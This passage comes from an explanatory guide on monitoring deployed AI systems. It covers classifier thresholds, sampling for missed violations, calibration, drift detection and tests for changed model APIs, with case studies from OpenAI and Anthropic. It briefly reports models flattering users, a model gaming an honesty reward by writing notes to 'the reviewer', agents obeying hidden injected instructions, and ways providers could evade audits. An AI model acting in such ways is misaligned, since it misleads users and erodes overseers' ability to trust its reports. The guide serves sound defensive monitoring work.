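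*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar overlap on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models overlapped more, so choosing a more accurate second monitor doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first's.

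Neither study measured false alarms in a cascade. Correlation between the monitors can improve recall there, because violations that one monitor detects may be easier for the other to detect. Still, both studies give an operator good reason to choose a second monitor that works differently from the first, and to test it on cases the first has flagged.

### Choosing a threshold from costs and capacity

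In principle, the right threshold follows from two costs. Let M be the cost of missing a violation and F the cost of a false alarm. If a case has probability p of being a violation, ignoring it costs pM on average and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any case with more than a 0.1% chance of being a violation. A classifier's score is rarely a true probability, so the operator first has to estimate that chance by having people label a sample of cases at each score level.

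The average precision of the queue is a poor guide to whether the threshold should move. The invented service's first monitor produces about 53 false flags for each true one. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall from 95% to 97% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1%. It would catch 20 more violations but add 50,000 false flags, or 2,500 for each extra violation caught. The change is worth making only if a miss is more than 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

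How much a false alarm matters depends on what the flag triggers. A second check by software may cost a fraction of a cent, while a wrongful ban can take away a user's account, so one monitor may need a separate threshold for each action. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of monitors for attacks on websites, estimates that its cheaper model would cost about $93,000 a year to run on ten million requests a day. If that model sends 0.5% of harmless traffic to a second check, that check becomes the larger expense once it costs more than about half a cent per case. Five minutes of a person's time costs far more than that, so human review would take most of the money.

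The harm from a missed violation is much harder to estimate, especially when it is a death or an attack. Reviewing some cases is also less valuable because a flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. An operator who can't estimate the harm from a miss can set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that detects the most violations within it.

Staffing often sets that limit. A team of 30 can review 2,160 cases a day, so the operator can sort the day's conversations by score and send the top 2,160 for review. The lowest score in that group becomes the threshold. This keeps the workload steady, but the team probably misses more violations on a day with twice as many, because it still reads the same number of cases.

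With a fixed threshold, the queue can grow beyond what the team can review. If the first monitor's false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 0.75%, the second would pass on about 2,355 cases a day, and 30 reviewers would fall behind by 195 cases each day. Even at 0.5%, the estimated 26 reviewers could read only 1,872 cases a day, 17 more than the average queue, and random variation alone would push the queue above that limit on about a third of days.

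A tight limit on false alarms can also change which classifier is best. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared its own classifier with a DeepSeek model, and their F1 scores on harmful requests were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%. Even 5% would mean about 500,000 false flags a day at the hypothetical service, so its operator would need test results at a much lower false-alarm rate.

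Reasoning can make a classifier worse at thresholds strict enough to allow few false positives. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting a safety classifier reason before answering raised its overall accuracy. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 13.8% of violations with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. Newer models may behave differently, but operators should test any classifier at the threshold they will use.

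### Estimating the violations that nobody flagged

The invented service's first monitor misses about 50 violations a day among 9.95 million unflagged conversations, or roughly 1 in 200,000. A random sample of about 200,000 unflagged conversations would contain one missed violation on average, and one reviewer would need almost 2,800 working days to read it.

Finding no violations in a smaller sample proves little. If a random sample of n cases contains no violations, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. This statistical shortcut is called the rule of three. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, applied it to 600 conversations read by clinicians, which gives an upper limit of 0.5%. At the invented service, that limit would allow nearly 50,000 missed violations a day, about a thousand times the true number.

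The second monitor's misses are much easier to find. It dismisses 95 violations a day, almost twice as many as the first monitor misses, among only about 49,000 dismissed cases. A random sample of about 520 of those cases would contain one violation on average. Sampling each monitor's dismissed cases separately is therefore far more efficient than sampling all the unreviewed traffic together.

The same idea works within the 9.95 million conversations that the first monitor passed. Reviewers can read more of those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and fewer of the rest. They then have to correct for the uneven sampling. If case i had a probability qᵢ of entering the sample, and yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

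missed violations ≈ Σ yᵢ / qᵢ

Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 40 of the 50 missed violations. Reviewers read 5,000 of these conversations and 5,000 of the other 9.85 million. They will find about two violations in the high-scoring group. Each conversation in that group had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each violation found there counts as 20, for an estimate of 40. Without this weighting, the estimate from two violations in 10,000 conversations would be about 2,000 misses a day.

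The sample will almost always miss the other ten violations. If reviewers did find one, it would count as 1,970, and the estimate would jump from 40 to about 2,000. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but too low on most days. This kind of sampling is good at finding near misses but poor at finding violations that the monitor scores as clearly harmless, so an operator still needs other ways to look for those.

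Pinterest samples in this way every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of being chosen depends on its views multiplied by its risk score, and a small constant added to the score gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. In three policy areas, samples weighted by score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

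Relying too heavily on the scores to select cases makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, which made the uncertainty range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few cases with huge corrections dominated the estimate. When they made the simulated scores less informative, the range widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, as long as the operator records each case's chance of selection.

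How much work this saves depends on the data. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided cases into groups and weighted the sampling by score within each group. For a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate of about 1%, the squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling, using 100 labels each. On credit-default data, where errors were much more common, it was about 70% of that from random sampling. On another set of digits, weighting by score without the groups worked better.

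Using an AI judge to label the sample makes larger samples practical, but the base-rate problem returns. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of the violations it reports will be false. Among the invented service's unflagged conversations, the same judge would report about 200 false violations for every real one.

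If the operator knows the judge's recall r and false positive rate f, a standard correction can recover the true rate from the measured one:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

If the measured rate is 0.19% and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, correcting for the judge's errors gives a true rate of about 0.1%. This correction works poorly when violations are much rarer than the judge's false alarms, because a tiny error in the estimated false positive rate can then be larger than the true rate. People would have to check every violation the judge reported in the unflagged conversations.

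### Alarms with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that gives the right false positive rate on test data may give a different rate in use. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on one set of emails and applied them to another. With Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, as the classifier, the rate on the new emails was 4%. The model had used only 11 different scores, so the researchers could not adjust the threshold finely. A fourfold increase at the invented service would raise its false flags to 200,000 a day.

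Conformal calibration, a method based on ranking, makes such surprises less likely. The operator collects a fresh set of cases that people have confirmed as harmless, scores them with the finished classifier, and flags a new case only if very few of them score as high or higher. With 999 harmless cases and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is nine. A harmless new case from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has at most a 1% chance of being flagged.

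This lowered Claude's false positive rate to 0.8%, but it also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o produced only ten different scores, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Bista and colleagues concluded that an operator should reject it for this purpose. Calibration can set a safe threshold, but it can't improve the classifier's ability to distinguish violations from harmless cases.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) applies a similar method to monitoring outputs while the model is still producing them. A separate model, the verifier, scores the output's safety after each token, reasoning step or reply. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a single fixed threshold. During calibration, a safe output counts as a false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any point.

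This way of counting matters because small error rates add up over a long output. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten steps if the steps are independent.

Schirmer and colleagues offer two ways to set the threshold from labelled outputs. The first keeps the false alarm rate below the target on average across the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 999 safe outputs and a target of 5%, it picks the highest threshold that causes no more than 49 false alarms. An unlucky calibration set can still give a rate above 5%. The second adds a safety margin so that the rate stays below the target for, say, 95% of possible calibration sets. This makes the threshold stricter and usually requires more data.

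Both guarantees assume that the calibration outputs are exchangeable with those the monitor will check in use, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. New users, a model update or a new kind of attack can break this assumption, and the guarantees may then fail without visible signs.

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitors on solutions to maths problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% correctly, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Both methods kept false alarms within their targets. They caught wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more complex method that trains a separate statistical model for each step. The more complex method caught more of the wrong solutions in some tests, though one version of it exceeded its false alarm limit.

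On harmful text, the results depended mainly on the verifier. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs in a matching dataset when they used a verifier trained to spot harm token by token. They caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in a set of red-team attacks when the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. Replacing the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words took almost no computation, but on the maths problems it cut detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm rate near 30%.

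These results provide little evidence about the invented service because the lowest target tested was 5%, ten times the service's false positive rate. The guarantee also covers only the false positive rate, so the operator would still need the base rate to work out how many flags were correct.

Certifying a lower false alarm rate takes more calibration data. Gao shows that certifying a rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. By the same formula, 0.5% takes about 600 and 0.01% about 30,000. Harmless cases are easy to find, since almost any randomly chosen conversation is harmless.

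Schirmer and colleagues' method can also limit missed violations instead of false alarms, but then the calibration set must contain violations. Their averaging method needs at least 19 of them to guarantee a miss rate of 5%, and a random sample from the invented service would need about 190,000 conversations to include that many. Red-team attacks supply violations faster, but they may differ from what real users do, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. A low limit on misses also increased false alarms in their maths tests.

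Gao's own experiment shows how far a threshold can miss its target. Some of the material a language model agent read during its tasks contained hidden malicious instructions, and activation probes predicted whether the agent would obey them. One probe ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time, but it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms. Two other monitors, set for 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao considers the test too small for firm conclusions because it fell just short of the 40 unsafe cases planned.

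## Detecting drift in the model, its users and the monitor

A threshold that suits a monitor now may be wrong a few months later. Suppose the number of violations that reviewers confirm each week rises by a fifth. Users may be making more harmful requests, the model may be refusing fewer of them, the monitor may be catching a larger share of violations, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Each of these is a form of drift and needs a different response. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the open challenges in monitoring deployed AI.

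### Four sources of drift

Users' inputs change for ordinary reasons, such as exam season, an election or a new trick for getting round a chatbot's refusals. The mix of outputs then changes too, even if the model would answer any given prompt as it did before.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage was about a fifth smaller. Facchini distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it serves a model, from product drift, where it replaces or retires the model behind a name. Customers see the same name in both cases, and nothing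 in the answers shows the change.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a larger change. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API name (an API is the interface through which other programs use a model). Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

Drift can also change one behaviour without changing a closely related one. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases. A single summary score might not have shown any of this.

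The monitor's error rates can change even if nobody changes the monitor. A classifier trained on last year's scams may miss this year's, and a burst of harmless crime fiction can raise its false positive rate. An update to the chatbot can also change the error rates, because the new answers may be in a style that was absent from the classifier's training data.

Finally, reviewers can change their standard as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine developers building automated checks for a model that picked out named entities in 100 tweets. The developers graded some outputs as good or bad, and a program used the grades to choose the checks. Five developers wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that included an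 entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Their study was small and didn't involve safety reviewers, so operators can't use it to predict how quickly a trained team's standard will change. But people who write a safety policy also can't foresee every case, and reviewers have to settle the unclear ones as they arrive. The later standard may well be better, but labels from before and after the change are no longer comparable, and a rise in measured precision may only mean that reviewers now count more cases as violations. One developer mentioned giving bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones, so steady labels don't prove that people still agree with the standard.

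An operator can tell these sources apart by repeating a measurement with most things held fixed.

| Check | What stays fixed | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same test prompts to the model | The inputs | The model or its serving software changed |
| Run stored outputs through the monitor again | The inputs and outputs | Someone changed the monitor or its settings |
| Have reviewers judge old cases again without seeing the earlier verdicts | The cases | The reviewers' standard changed |
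| Compare the topics of users' messages with an earlier period | The program that assigns topics | Users are asking about different things |

Running stored outputs through the monitor cannot show whether it misses a new kind of fraud, because an unchanged classifier will always give an old output the same score. Detecting such misses requires recent cases with fresh labels.

### Comparing traffic with a baseline

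A basic procedure for detecting drift has six steps:

1. Choose a baseline period in which people have checked that the system was working acceptably.
2. Compare the distribution of recent traffic with the baseline, for example by topic, length or refusal rate.
3. Send the model a fixed set of test prompts every day.
4. Add up small changes over time, so that a slow shift eventually raises an alarm.
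5. After an alarm, find the source before changing any threshold.
6. Reset the baseline once someone has explained and accepted the change, and keep the old one.

The baseline determines which changes an operator can see. If an operator compares each week only with the week before, a refusal rate that rises by 0.05 percentage points a week may never raise an alarm, although it would go from 4% to 6.6% in a year. A fixed baseline would reveal the rise but would also set off alarms over holidays and news events, so many operators will need both.

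The population stability index (PSI) is a common way to compare two distributions. For each category, let b be its share in the baseline and a its share now. Then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Suppose 50% of a chatbot's conversations were about schoolwork, 30% about programming and 20% about health, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Schoolwork contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5), or about 0.022. Programming contributes nothing because its share did not change, and health contributes (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 / 0.2), or about 0.041. The total is about 0.063.

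A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a PSI below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one. The rule doesn't account for sample size. If each set of shares came from 100 conversations, chance would produce a PSI of 0.063 or more about one time in five. With 1,000 conversations per set, chance would almost never produce a PSI that high.

The index also barely responds to changes in rare categories. If violations doubled from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 2 in 10,000, the PSI calculated over two categories, violations and everything else, would be about 0.00007. An operator can use topic shares to detect that users have changed, but needs another method to count rare violations.

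The PSI needs categories, and a model's answers often have none. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs only a way to measure how similar two items are. The operator takes a sample from before and one from now, and calculates

MMD = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If nothing has changed, an old item resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the MMD is about zero. In the topic example, the similarity can be set to 1 if two conversations have the same topic and 0 otherwise. The probability of a match is then 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 for two old conversations, 0.34 for two new ones, and 0.35 for an old and a new one. The MMD is 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.02. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this kind of similarity to compare which tools an AI agent chooses.

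Exact matches between whole answers are too rare to be useful, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Two answers that begin alike and then diverge still count as partly similar.

A permutation test checks whether the result could be due to chance. The program pools the old and new samples, then randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the 1,000 random splits give a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test's main advantage for text is that it needs no assumption about how the answers vary.

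### Adding up small changes

A slow or slight change may stay within normal variation every day. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects it by adding up the daily excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the day's distance from the baseline, measured in standard deviations of ordinary daily variation. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The sum never falls below zero, and it triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h.

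Suppose a chatbot refuses 4% of requests on average, with a daily standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. An update raises the average by one standard deviation, to 4.2%. The sum then grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day on average, so it reaches a limit of 4 after about eight days. The table compares two limits with a simpler rule, which raises an alarm if a single day is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. Its figures apply when daily values are independent and follow a bell curve.

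| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Any day above 3 standard deviations | 741 days | 44 days |
| CUSUM with h = 4 | 336 days | 8 days |
| CUSUM with h = 5 | 930 days | 10 days |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 delays detection by two days but makes false alarms almost three times as rare. This seems worthwhile for one chart, and more so for an operator with many, since fifty independent charts with a limit of 4 would raise a false alarm about once a week. An operator can also run the single-day rule alongside the chart, because it reacts faster to a sudden large failure.

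Real traffic also has weekly cycles. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays removes most of that pattern before the sum begins.

### Why the flag rate misleads

The share of conversations that the monitor flags is the easiest number to put on such a chart, since it needs no labels. When violations are rare, it mostly measures false alarms. At the invented service from the discussion of thresholds, with 10 million conversations a day, a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, three different kinds of drift would have these effects:

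| | True flags | False flags | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 950 | 49,995 | 50,945 | |
| Violations double | 1,900 | 49,990 | 51,890 | +2% |
| False positive rate rises to 0.6% | 950 | 59,994 | 60,944 | +20% |
| Recall falls by half | 475 | 49,995 | 50,470 | −1% |

If real harm doubled, the flag rate would barely change, but a slight rise in the monitor's false positive rate would look like a crisis. If the monitor lost half its recall, the flag rate would fall by about 1%, and an operator might even welcome the drop.

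In principle, the operator can correct the flag rate with the formula that recovers a true rate from an AI judge's labels. Before the drift, this gives (0.50945% − 0.5%) / (95% − 0.5%), or 0.01%, which is the true base rate. But the operator has to enter the monitor's recall and false positive rate, and either may have drifted. If the false positive rate has risen to 0.6% and the operator still enters 0.5%, the formula gives a base rate of about 0.12%, nearly 12 times the true one. If it has fallen to 0.49% and the operator still enters 0.5%, the result is a negative base rate.

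Reading a random sample of flags works better. Reviewers would normally confirm about 19 of 1,000 flags. They would confirm about 37 after a doubling of violations, and about 16 after the rise in false positives. The increase to 37 is large enough to stand out. The drop to 16 isn't, but together with a 20% jump in flags it suggests that the monitor is making more mistakes. At five minutes a case, one reviewer needs about 14 working days to read the sample, so a service might repeat the check monthly or after an alarm. The sample can't show whether recall has fallen. Detecting that requires recent violations found without the monitor's help, for example through user reports.

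### The dispute over GPT-4's prime numbers

Fixed test prompts keep changes in users out of the comparison, but a badly chosen set can mislead. In the best-known example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Many users who already suspected that the model had got worse took this as proof.

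Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the right answer in the original test was always "prime", this change in the model's default guess looked like a collapse in ability.

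Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the study. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This only partly answers the objection, because Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without properly testing any number. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to prevent this shortcut.

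The revised study gives a more convincing explanation for the drop. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but the June version mostly stopped doing so, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap. The biggest change was in whether GPT-4 followed the instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes in behaviour can break products that rely on a model, even if its abilities are intact.

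A safety monitor's test set needs harmless requests that look similar to harmful ones. A set made only of harmful requests can't show whether a model has become better at recognising harm or now refuses everything.

The operator also has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that in Chen and colleagues' work, a single version's answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. In a second maths task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June, far more than either figure.

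### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A company that rents a model can't see when the provider changes it, so researchers have developed tests that detect changes from outside. Gao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the outputs of 31 commercial APIs in the summer of 2024 with those of Meta's published versions of four Llama models, and 11 of the APIs differed. Each check cost less than a dollar. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as storing the model's weights at lower precision, 77.4% of the time.

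*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that repeating that test every hour would cost about $146 a year per model, compared with 14 cents for the method it proposes. This method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training.

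Researchers checked 189 API endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference between one day's answers and the next exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. This rule detects sudden replacements but would miss a gradual shift, and the researchers suggest CUSUM as an alternative. They had no way to confirm most of the changes. Of the four providers they reported contacting, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

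Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through one large gateway return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. With the randomness setting at zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these borderline prompts can produce either. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens appears. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

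Both methods test for any change, and much of what they detect may be harmless. Detecting fraud by a provider is harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and use the advertised model only for those, or answer some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in their settings and hidden instructions, so a strict test will wrongly flag some of them.

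*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. Across 26 honest endpoints, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting, with 200 requests, that a provider had replaced the model in 10% of answers. In the same comparison, Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected the replacements once the company had adjusted them to tolerate honest differences. API-TAIL also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The method works only for models whose weights the tester can run.

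Tests that need few resources are most useful to an operator as early warnings. An alarm from one of them is a reason to rerun the safety tests that day and to check whether the monitor's threshold still gives the intended error rates.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

Two well-documented cases show how drift can go unnoticed at a company that already measures a great deal. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

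The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", mostly in its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the trial than to the testers' concerns, and launched the model.

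The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training signal had taught the model to earn good ratings. A model that flatters people will tend to get good ratings, so the trial was very unlikely to reveal flattery. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but would not have fixed this problem.

OpenAI detected the problem quickly after the launch. It watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

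OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on the basis of qualitative judgement. The second promise is more important because the next model may have a problem that no test covers, and a tester's unease may again be the only sign before launch.

### Anthropic's serving faults

In the other case, the model itself hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the software that served Claude.

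The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than average. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix took longer to reach some other platforms.

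The second fault began on August 25. A wrong setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might include Thai characters. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third came from new code for choosing each token, deployed at about the same time. With this change, engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. They believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12.

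Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints, and it opened an investigation only late that month. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On September 12, over five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

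Anthropic also had evaluations, trial releases to small groups and spot checks. It says the evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of requests affected may be another reason. Suppose a normal server fails 10% of test prompts and a wrongly configured one fails 30%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would need over 400,000 test results from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, it would need about 1,200 of each. If it compared the two types of server directly, about 50 results from each would be enough.

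Splitting results by server, platform and version is more useful than running a larger test, provided somebody has thought of the right split. The tests also need to take the same route as users' requests, because a test sent straight to a healthy server can't reveal a routing error. Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems and develop evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software.

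In 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the product around the model, one of which lowered how much the model reasoned. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users again reported very different symptoms. Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20.

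*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes a description of another of the changes, which was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The API and the model were unaffected, so none of the tests that query an API from outside could have detected the bug. A daily set of single prompts would also have missed it, even if sent through Claude Code. To detect it, a test would have had to start a session, leave it for over an hour, and then continue for several turns.

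## Finding failures that no classifier was trained to catch

Drift tests and charts track quantities somebody has chosen to measure, and safety classifiers detect harms somebody has written into a policy, but some failures fall into neither group. In February 2026, while training the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had carried the habit over from training tasks that did mention one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty, and the company undid three days of training. Notes to a reviewer break no rule on violence or fraud, so a classifier trained on such rules would not be expected to flag them.

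### Unusual cases and harmful cases

Anomaly detection ranks cases by how unusual they are, which is a poor guide to how harmful they are. Asking a chatbot to translate a recipe into Old Norse is very unusual but harmless. If someone asks it for a polite email telling a customer to confirm her bank details, the purpose may be fraud, even though the email looks like thousands of other business emails.

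Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, and a detector flags the 1,000 strangest. The numbers are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual (flagged) | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary-looking | 400 | 98,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 410 | 99,590 | 100,000 |

The detector's precision is 1% and its recall is 2.4%. Of the 1,000 conversations it flagged, ten were harmful, and it missed the other 400 harmful ones. A random sample of 1,000 would have contained about four, so the detector does better than chance, but not by much. If the 400 it missed are scam letters, a classifier trained on scam letters might flag most of them, but it would be little help with the ten if they are of a kind nobody foresaw.

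Recall is the wrong measure of an anomaly detector, because the first example of a new kind of failure lets people write a rule, collect more examples and train a classifier, while the fiftieth adds little. A reviewer with an hour should read one or two flags of each kind rather than just the fifty with the highest scores, which may all come from one user with an unusual but harmless interest.

### Distance from normal conversations

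One way to measure strangeness uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and training makes the lists similar for texts with similar meanings. A common measure of how far apart two embeddings are is the cosine distance:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To get a · b, we multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products add up to 0, so the distance is 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

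An operator can build a detector from this in five steps:

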